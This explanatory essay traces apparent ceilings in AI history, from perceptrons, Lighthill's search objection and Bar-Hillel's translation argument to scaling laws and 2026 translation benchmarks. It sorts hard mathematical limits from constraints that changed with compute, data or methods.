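# Ceilings in the history of AI: which limits were real and which came from conditions that could change

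## What a ceiling is, and how a removable one arises

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since 1960 the field has many times seemed to reach a ceiling, a level that progress or use seems unable to pass. Some of those ceilings followed from mathematics and still stand. Others came from the price of computers, a shortage of data or skilled people, slow adoption or the law, and they disappeared when those conditions changed. People working under a ceiling often cannot tell which kind it is. The American oil industry offers an example from outside AI.

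In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told an industry meeting in San Antonio that US oil output would soon peak. His paper, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956), started from an estimate that the country would produce about 150 billion barrels in total, including a little over 50 billion already pumped. Yearly output had to start and end at zero and add up to that total, and almost any plausible curve that did so peaked at about 1965. Raising the estimate by 50 billion barrels, as much as eight East Texas oil fields, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

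U.S. crude oil output peaked in 1970. The peak was nearly 20 percent higher than Hubbert had forecast, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, but people remembered the date. His forecast for the lower 48 states looked exact when he died in 1989 and still fairly good around 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *The remarkable renaissance in US fossil fuel production* (2019). But the forecast eventually failed, as U.S. production reached 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018 and passed the 1970 record. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019) attributes the growth mainly to horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock with fluid under pressure.

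The forecast's weak point was visible in 1956. Hubbert counted only oil "producible by methods now in use", which recovered about a third of the oil underground, and expected better methods to slow the decline but not to delay the peak much. That was sound for the ten or fifteen years Hubbert had in mind, but not once companies could profitably extract oil from shale and similar rock. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University says the forecast stopped holding at that point.

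### Where limits come from

A binding constraint is the input or condition that limits the result at a given time, so that more of anything else helps little. It is a removable constraint if money, invention, time or a change of rules can lift it. A hard limit comes from mathematics or physics, and no amount of spending can lift it. A plateau is a period when a measure of progress stops rising or rises much more slowly, and it looks the same whatever the cause.

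Oil has a hard limit, and Hubbert's arithmetic for it still works. US output grew by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings from the 1903 level of 100 million barrels would give 100 billion barrels a year, which no drilling technique could sustain for long from a finite stock. The ceiling the American industry met in 1970 was a good deal lower than this hard limit, and it came from a constraint that could be removed.

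Price is a softer kind of limit, where people know how to do something but nobody will pay for it. In AI the price is usually that of compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 by the age of 30, and that the largest AI training runs passed that total only around 2023. On that estimate, anyone who said before then that a human skill was beyond machines had never seen a machine trained with as much compute as a human brain uses by the age of 30.

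Some ceilings exist because people lack knowledge. Farmers once depended on natural deposits, many of them in Chile, for nitrogen fertiliser, although the air had always contained nitrogen. Around 1910 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and the chemical company BASF put it to use in 1913, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Erdil gives a parallel from AI. In an influential 2013 paper on jobs and computers, Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on whether a programmer can write down the rules. That was a fair description of software at the time, but deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, made it wrong within a decade. Erdil grants that extrapolating from present systems works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but it becomes unreliable for tasks AI cannot yet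 do at all.

Institutions also impose limits through laws, licences, contracts and the settled habits of firms. A product that works and costs little may still have to wait for a regulator's permission or for customers to reorganise their work around it. These limits are hard to forecast because a single vote can lift one, while another can last a generation.

Real cases combine these sources. With American oil, there is little point in asking whether knowledge or price was the sole cause, since new drilling methods mattered because they made the oil cheap enough to sell.

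### How a bottleneck comes to look like a law

A small piece of economics explains why removable constraints fool careful observers. Suppose a workshop's output Y depends on its machines, K, and its workers, L, and neither can easily do the other's job:

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With one unit each of K and L, output is 1. If L stays at 1 while the number of machines, K, grows, the term 0.5/K shrinks towards zero but 0.5/L stays at 0.5. The denominator therefore never falls below 0.5, and output never exceeds 2.

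| Machines (K) | Output with L = 1 | Output with L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 3.99 |
| without limit | approaches 2 | approaches 4 |

Someone who recorded only K and Y would see output level off. The first tenfold increase in machines adds 0.82 to output, the next adds 0.16, and the one after that adds less than 0.02. A curve would fit these points perfectly and give a precise ceiling of 2, which the observer would naturally take for a law. But the law would fail as soon as the workshop took on a second worker.

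The formula also gives a test for which constraint is binding. With ten machines and one worker, doubling the machines raises output from 1.82 to 1.90, while doubling the workers raises it to 3.33, so the number of workers is the binding constraint. With 100 workers and the same ten machines, output is 18.2, and the machines now set a ceiling of 20.

How much this matters depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. An elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling, though sometimes one too high to matter, and at 1 or above there is none. The workshop's elasticity is 0.5, which puts its ceiling at 2. With the same equal weights and an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling would be 512. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds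 the same property into its model, where an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on what extra capital alone can yield.

The figure of 0.5 is consistent with the evidence in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour across the economy. The paper treats production as a chain of tasks with "weak links", where total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

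Automation can strengthen weak links, as hiring can. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, essentially all the productivity growth of American private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. They attribute that growth to moving one task after another from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. The size of the effect is uncertain, since they asked ChatGPT to estimate how far automation had gone and warned that the numbers would change. The elasticity of substitution is also hard to estimate where data are thin. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it at 2.58 between compute and researchers under one specification, which implies no ceiling, and at roughly zero under another, which implies a very low one.

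### Inputs and ceilings in language models

Most of the recent argument about ceilings in AI concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model processes text in tokens, which average roughly three-quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

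Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token one chance in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model by rewarding successful answers or actions. So although loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, a plateau in loss is not the same as a plateau in what the finished product can do.

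A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's loss and its size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell smoothly, in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take around a million times as much compute. These improvements were small for the compute required, but they were predictable, which is why the result mattered to people deciding whether to pay for a bigger model.

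Each of these regularities held only while the other inputs were not the bottleneck. For model size N and data D together, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L = [(N_c/N)^r + D_c/D]^0.095

where N_c and D_c are constants and r is about 0.74. This is the workshop again: a sum of two terms, each of which shrinks with one input only. If the two terms start out equal, a model of unlimited size on the same data lowers the loss by only about 6 percent. To make a model eight times larger without a penalty, a developer needs roughly five times the data.

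Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a revised formula for the loss in 2022, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which A, B and the exponents are constants that researchers fit to the data. The last two terms are removable limits, because they shrink as model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) grow. The first term, E, is a hard limit. It is the loss of an ideal model, and *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) equates it with the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a perfect reader.

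The power law itself has no such standing. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges that it remains unclear why loss should follow a power law, so the law summarises what happened over the range that researchers tried. Loss can also fall faster than the law predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

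People who expect a ceiling often draw growth as an S-curve, or logistic curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Its formula is y = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))), where c is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t0 is the inflection point, when growth begins to slow and the curve has reached half its ceiling. Well before that point, the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth with no ceiling, so early data give very little information about c. The formula also treats c as a constant, but a ceiling set by a removable constraint can rise.

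Hubbert's own paper describes an oil peak that was later surpassed with new technology. In Illinois, prospectors who relied on surface geology made most of the discoveries open to them within about five years of 1905, and output then declined for a quarter of a century. In 1937 a new round of exploration began with the seismograph, which maps buried rock from the way shock waves travel through it. Output peaked again in 1940, considerably higher than before. Hubbert expected a third cycle from deeper, unexplored rocks, but he drew a single peak for the country as a whole.

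### Four questions for each case

Sorting the ceilings in AI's history comes down to asking the same things of each one:

1. What exactly was limited?
2. Which condition caused the limit?
3. Did that condition change, and how?
4. What became binding next?

The first question is easy to overlook. Hubbert's forecast was about yearly crude oil production with 1950s extraction methods, but people came to repeat it as a claim about how much oil America had. People stretch claims about AI in the same way, from one program or method to machines in general.

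For the second, the workshop suggests looking for an input that nobody is plotting. The third needs dates as well as a yes or no, because a removable constraint can last a long time. American oil output took 48 years to pass its old record, and a forecaster who called the decline permanent in 1980 would have looked right for an entire career. The fourth helps avoid the opposite mistake of assuming that no limits remain once a ceiling is gone. American oil companies can now reach the oil in shale, but as Conversable Economist observes, world markets still set its price, and that price determines which wells are worth drilling.

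## Perceptrons and exhaustive search: limits proved in 1969 and argued in 1973

One of the earliest ceilings in AI rested on a mathematical proof that still stands. The proof concerned the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. The perceptron sorted images into two categories and adjusted its connections after each wrong answer. According to The Conversation, The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

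A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. After a mistake, it shifts the weights a little towards the right answer. If any set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, this procedure finds one. But for some very simple tasks, no such weights exist.

The usual example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

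| Input x1 | Input x2 | XOR | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 must exceed θ, which contradicts the last row. Training therefore cannot find weights that satisfy every row.

Adding a layer to a perceptron lets it compute XOR. One unit, OR, fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, and another, AND, fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. A final unit computes XOR by firing when OR minus AND exceeds 0.5. Researchers in the 1960s knew that an extra layer made this possible.

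### What Minsky and Papert proved

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied machines that add up features instead of single pixels, where a feature can be any yes-or-no function of a group of pixels. They asked how large the groups have to be. Parity is the question of whether a picture contains an odd number of black pixels, and XOR is the case with two pixels. They proved that computing parity requires at least one feature that depends on every pixel in the picture.

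The proof starts with a picture of n pixels and features that each look at no more than k of them. Shuffling the pixels never changes the number of black ones, so if some set of weights computes parity, the weighted total averaged over all shuffles computes it too. That average depends only on m, the number of black pixels, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be above the threshold when m is odd and at or below it when m is even, so it has to change sides n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least n. In a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, at least one feature therefore has to look at all 400.

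This weakened the case for perceptrons, whose appeal was that they combined many easily computed, local observations. Minsky and Papert also showed that deciding whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, requires larger features as the picture grows.

Both results are about machines with one layer of adjustable weights. The book contains no comparable theorem about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Many readers nonetheless treated the judgment and the theorems as a single finding.

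### Why the research stopped

In a popular version of the history, the book killed neural networks, the family of learning machines that includes the perceptron, because the field read its proofs as showing that they had no future. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and to its growing control over money and authority. Researchers closer to the subject drew a range of conclusions from the same mathematics. When neural networks came back in the late 1980s, the field rewrote its official history.

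The dates are also evidence against the popular version. The Stanford Research Institute built a neural network machine, MINOS II, in 1962. By 1966, three years before the book came out, its group had turned to Shakey, a robot that planned its actions using symbolic methods.

*The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that technical limits kept neural networks from scaling, and its readers debated how severe those limits were. One used as a benchmark TD-Gammon, a neural network of the early 1990s that played strong backgammon after about 2 × 10^13 operations of training. A purpose-built grid of 10,000 magnetic-core weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, could have done that training in a little over two days. A computer engineer objected that machines of the period kept costs down by reusing a small amount of circuitry, while a neural network needs all its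 weights for every answer. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, performed at best about three million operations a second and would have taken around eleven weeks. The experiment would have been very expensive, but perhaps not impossible for a laboratory that knew it would work.

No laboratory could have known, because nobody had a good way to train the middle layer. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's answer with the right answer, but there is no given right answer for a unit in the middle. Threshold units make training even harder because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

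David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution in *Nature* in 1986. They replaced the threshold with a smooth curve running from 0 to 1, so that each small change in a weight has a small, calculable effect on the error. Backpropagation then works from the output backwards:

- For an output unit that answered y where the right answer was d, the error signal is δ = (y − d) · y(1 − y), where y(1 − y) is the slope of the smooth curve.
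- For a middle unit with output h, the signal is δ = h(1 − h) · Σ w_k δ_k, a sum over the later units k that it feeds, each weighted by its connection w_k.
- Each weight then changes by −η · δ · x, where x is the input it carries, δ is the signal of the unit it feeds and η is the size of the step.

One backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass and gives a correction for every weight. Changing the weights one at a time to measure each one's effect would take 20,000 forward passes for a network with 20,000 weights.

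In one of their experiments, a network with six inputs and two middle units learned to detect whether a pattern was symmetrical after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. That is roughly ten million operations, or a few seconds on the CDC 6600. So for small demonstrations, the obstacle in 1969 was the lack of a training method, since the hardware of the day could have run one. Paul Werbos had worked out the method in a 1974 doctoral thesis, but it got little notice.

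The networks that learned parity in the 1980s were consistent with the theorems, because they had middle units connected to every input, as Minsky and Papert's result requires. In the enlarged 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, the two doubted that success on toy problems would carry over to large ones, and for years that doubt was reasonable. Neural networks were now limited by data and compute, and they did not become the leading approach to image recognition until 2012.

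### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Symbolic AI soon met a ceiling of its own. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, to help it decide which AI research to support. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and discussion. John McCarthy, who had named the field and so was not a neutral reader, noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers.

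Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. When each step of a problem offers several choices, the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he concluded that general algorithms soon became impractically slow and needed detailed rules of thumb for each problem, and that chess programs played no better than human amateurs. He expected researchers to abandon the field's central project, building general-purpose robots, within 25 years. The British government cut AI funding at most universities.

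The arithmetic behind the objection is easy to reproduce for board games, counting each player's move as one turn.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in a typical position | 35 | 250 |
| Turns in a typical game | 80 | 150 |
| Possible lines of play | 35^80, about 10^123 | 250^150, about 10^360 |
| Distinct legal positions | about 5 × 10^44 | about 2 × 10^170 |

A computer that had examined 10^18 positions a second since the Big Bang would have examined about 4 × 10^35 by now. Visiting each chess position only once, instead of following every line of play, would still take about a billion times as long. For practical purposes, this is a hard limit on exhaustive search, but chess programs had never depended on exhaustive search.

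Chess programs look a limited number of turns ahead and then estimate who is winning. They also skip a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. If the moves are examined in a good order, this pruning reduces the number of positions to search d turns ahead from about 35^d to about 35^(d/2). IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 3.6 × 10^10 in three minutes. That is enough to look about seven turns ahead without pruning and nearly fourteen with ideal pruning. Deep Blue averaged around twelve. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, a year before the end of Lighthill's 25 years.

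Still, Deep Blue supports part of what Lighthill wrote. It evaluated positions using thousands of features that engineers had designed for chess with a grandmaster's advice, and these were of no use in other games. In Go, where nobody managed to write a good evaluation by hand, programs built the same way played far below the level of the best players.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the estimate instead. One neural network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, selected a few plausible moves, so the search had fewer to consider at each turn. A second network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated who was likely to win, so the search didn't have to look as far ahead. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone in 2017.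 That result is much harder to reconcile with Lighthill's view that people would have to supply the knowledge for each problem separately.

None of these programs plays perfectly, because that would take something like the exhaustive search that nobody can run. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponent won most of its games by building a kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged.

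### A limit on every method

The parity theorem and the arithmetic of search each limit one method. Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in a neural network, has limits like these and, since November 2026, one that applies to every method.

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger table reduces the total to about n^2.81. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It cannot be below 2, since the answer has n^2 entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

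For decades researchers lowered the known bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication by refining one technique, the laser method, and progress slowed to changes in the third decimal place. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described a new record that was also the end of that approach. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had already proved in 2014 that a broad class of such refinements could never get below about 2.308. Their theorem, like Minsky and Papert's, did not rule out other techniques. The record in early autumn 2026 was 2.371.

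In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. It starts from the multiplication of polynomials. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) proves the same bound in a different way, with a last step that fits in a few lines. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes 2a − 1 multiplications. One can extract matrix multiplications from many such products, with a value of at least a^(4ω/9) per product. This value can't exceed the number of multiplications used, so 2a − 1 ≥ a^(4ω/9) for every a. For large a this fails unless 4ω/9 is at most 1, so ω is at most 9/4.

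Within weeks, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the same ingredients could not do better than 9/4. But that limit applied only to this family of arguments, and a new idea had just gotten around the earlier barrier at 2.308.

OpenAI's second proof, released on November 24, ruled out that possibility. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the reasoning. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for those networks, so the algorithm cannot exist. The result holds for any sequence of exact arithmetic operations, including methods nobody has thought of. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or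 divisions for every n from 2 up. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside rebuild of the formal proof passed two separate checking programs.

Experts did not expect this. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2 and thought that proving any lower bound above 2 might be nearly as hard as resolving P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

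The lower bound makes very little difference for AI. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications with the schoolbook method and about 14 billion with Strassen's algorithm applied recursively down to single entries. The new lower bound is about 67 million. AI software mostly uses the schoolbook method, which suits chips with large grids of multipliers, so it does about a thousand times as many multiplications as the lower bound. Known algorithms cannot close that gap. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) gives an explicit algorithm with an exponent as close to 9/4 as one likes, but calls it "galactic" because its fixed overhead is so large that it would help only on matrices far larger than anyone uses. Chip designers have meanwhile made matrix multiplication cheaper by fitting more multipliers on a chip and storing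 numbers with fewer digits. The lower bound limits neither, because it only counts operations.

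## Machine translation: declared infeasible in 1960

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published what he considered a near-proof that computers would never translate as well as people. He had begun working on machine translation at MIT in 1951, when hardly anyone else was working on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about $3 million a year. Many of them were aiming at fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning text as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human correction.

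### The box in the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argued from a short passage in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Readers immediately choose the playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

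Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Grammar doesn't help, since the sentence is correct either way. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested working out a word's meaning from enough of the words on both sides of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

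Colleagues kept asking why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for a program that would do the same. Macklovitch (1995) likewise stressed that knowing the sizes is useless without the ability to reason about them.

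Bar-Hillel's conclusion went further than his argument. He had shown that translation requires knowledge of the world, and that in 1960 nobody knew how to supply it. But *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached the demonstration, calls the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His practical advice was more modest, proposing commercial centres where a machine produced a rough version and a human "post-editor" corrected it.

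### What ALPAC measured

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the research for the US agencies that funded it. For ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated sentences from six English translations of a Russian book. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, the three human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 and the three machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant readers could get the general idea only after considerable study. In a separate study, people reading physics texts in raw machine translation were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

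Correcting the output made it readable, but the US Air Force spent about $36 per 1,000 Russian words on corrected machine translation, compared with $33 on contract translators. An average document took 109 days to go through the machine process. Translators were not in short supply: one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. ALPAC estimated that the country spent some $22 million a year on translation, and said its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. The programs lacked knowledge, and the market was too small to justify a long search for it.

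The committee recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, and practical aids such as computer-made glossaries, but saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, substantial American funding for machine translation then stopped for about twenty years, although the University of Texas kept a project going until 1975. Several other projects, including Harvard's, had ended before the report. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the US government's need for Russian translation and ignoring commerce. He also thinks the committee's figure of $20 million spent in ten years was too high, and that machine translation research received closer to $12–13 million.

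Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, objected that scientists at two laboratories had preferred machine translation when they had the choice. He still thought the cut was timely, because the existing programs had already done most of what the computers and linguistics of the day allowed.

### Knowledge written by hand

Outside translation, AI researchers ran into the same obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. They could perform very well in a narrow field. MYCIN, built at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules. Outside experts rated 65 percent of its treatments for meningitis cases acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for members of Stanford's medical faculty.

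Engineers had to interview specialists and write down what they knew as rules, often only a few a day, and the rules kept going out of date. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which worked out the parts for each customer's computer, grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 6,200 in 1987, and its staff had to change around half of them every year. People in the field called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The programs also failed outside their specialty. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat often pointed out that a medical program, asked about a rusty old car, might diagnose measles.

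Lenat tried to solve the problem by writing the universal encyclopedia. He started the Cyc project in Texas in 1984 to encode common sense by hand, and in 1986 he estimated that it would need about 250,000 rules. By 2017 it held some 24.5 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times as many, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. Cyc found some paying customers but never became the general foundation that Lenat wanted. Bar-Hillel's judgment has held up well for encyclopedias written by hand.

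### Learning from parliamentary records

The way round the bottleneck was to stop writing rules. Canada's parliament publishes its debates in English and French, and around 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM used these records as training data. To translate a French sentence f, their system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English, and P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the probability that e is the right translation of f. The system estimated P(e) from English text and P(f | e) from the paired sentences.

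Nobody had marked which words corresponded, but the system could work it out from the pairs. Suppose the only data are "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". The system starts by giving all three French words an equal chance of translating each English word. It then weights each possible pairing by those chances, recalculates the chances from the weights, and repeats.

| Probability of | Start | After one pass | After two passes |
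|---|---|---|---|
| "la", given "the" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "maison", given "the" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "maison", given "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

"La" gains because it appears with "the" in both pairs. That makes "maison" the better explanation of "house". With more passes, the values in the first and last rows approach 1.

In the 1990 experiment, IBM's system translated 73 new sentences using a small vocabulary, and the team judged 48 percent of the translations acceptable. In US government tests in 1993, a later version scored 0.58 out of 1 for fluency, compared with 0.54 for Systran, a commercial system with hand-written rules. Systran still conveyed meaning more accurately, scoring 0.74 to 0.67, so IBM's data-driven system wasn't yet better overall. Human translators scored about 0.83 for fluency and 0.84 for accuracy.

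Later statistical systems, such as the one Google Translate offered from 2006, translated phrases instead of single words. They still considered just a few neighbouring words at a time, so they could translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly only by luck. They also needed large amounts of human-translated text.

### Neural networks and language models

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers and another to write the translation from that list. Long sentences strained the fixed-length list. The same year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, in which the network consults the entire source sentence again before writing each word. It gives every source word j a score e_j, converts the scores into weights

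α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

which add up to 1, and takes the average of its representations of the source words using those weights. A distant word can now influence the choice as easily as an adjacent one.

Google put a network of this kind into service in 2016. Bilingual raters scored translations on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the network 4.26 and human translators 4.64. From English to Spanish, the averages were 4.89, 5.43 and 5.50, so the network closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. The raters judged isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, without the context of a full document.

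Large language models removed the dependence on translated text. They are pretrained mainly on ordinary text, most of it in one language at a time, and they gained knowledge of the world as a by-product, since predicting the next word of a story about a toddler is easier for a model that has learned what a playpen is for. Tests designed by the computer scientist Hector Levesque show the change. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the French translation of "it" is *il* if the word refers to the trophy and *elle* if it refers to the suitcase, and replacing "big" with "small" switches the answer. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58 percent of such questions right, where guessing gives about half. Language models reached about 71 percent in early 2019 and 90 percent by the end of that year, though some of the questions had been on the web and could have been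 in the models' training data.

By 2024 the standard translation tests had become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that at the 2024 WMT, the field's annual competition, human annotators almost always gave the best system in each language 90 to 100 points out of 100, and that the top systems made barely any errors from English to Spanish. The organisers responded by selecting difficult texts and having 60 systems translate whole documents, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues describe in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025).

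### Translation in 2026

The most recent broad comparison is in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), which used language models as judges. The table gives scores out of 100 for two leading models. The first number in each pair is the average score from two Chinese judge models, and the second is from an OpenAI judge with a different scoring method.

| Test | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
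| English to and from 31 widely supported languages | 95 / 92 | 95 / 93 |
| English to and from 64 languages with less text | 94 / 88 | 95 / 91 |
| WMT's 2026 test | 89 / 82 | 89 / 81 |
| Mandarin to and from Cantonese, Tibetan, Uyghur and two others | 92 / 72 | 91 / 70 |

The judges agree closely on the big languages but differ by about 20 points on the last row, so claims of near-perfection there deserve caution. Human scoring is not much more reliable. When ten professional annotators scored the same Chinese–English translations, their scores for a single translation typically varied by about 16 points, so it has become difficult to tell excellent systems apart.

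The team's own models improved with extra data. An earlier version that covered 38 languages scored 64 on translation between Chinese and 64 languages outside that set. The new version, which covers 102 languages, scored 92.

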